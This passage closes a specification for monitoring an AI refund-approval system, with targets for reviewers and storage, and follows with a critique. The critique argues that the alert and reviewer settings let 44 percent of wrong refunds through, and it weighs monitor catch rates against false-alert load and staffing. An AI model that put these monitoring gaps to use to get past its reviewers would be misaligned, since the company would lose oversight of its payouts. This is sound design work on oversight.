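| Reviewers | At least 70% of flagged wrong refunds rejected, and at most 10% of correct ones | The same planted refunds, two minutes each | Accuracy, from 90%, because more time per case would need more staff |
| Storage | 1 GB a day, including text and index | Measure after the load test | Screenshots, which the company keeps only for flagged cases |

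The specification's weakest point is that its rows for alerts and reviewers allow 44 percent of wrong refunds to go through. If refunds were like the commands in Anthropic's test of auto mode, a monitor that caught 93 percent of the wrong ones would raise about 6,800 false alerts a day, and the company would need 28 reviewers instead of two. The company would probably do better to lower the 200-euro approval limit for the kinds of claim that are most often wrong.
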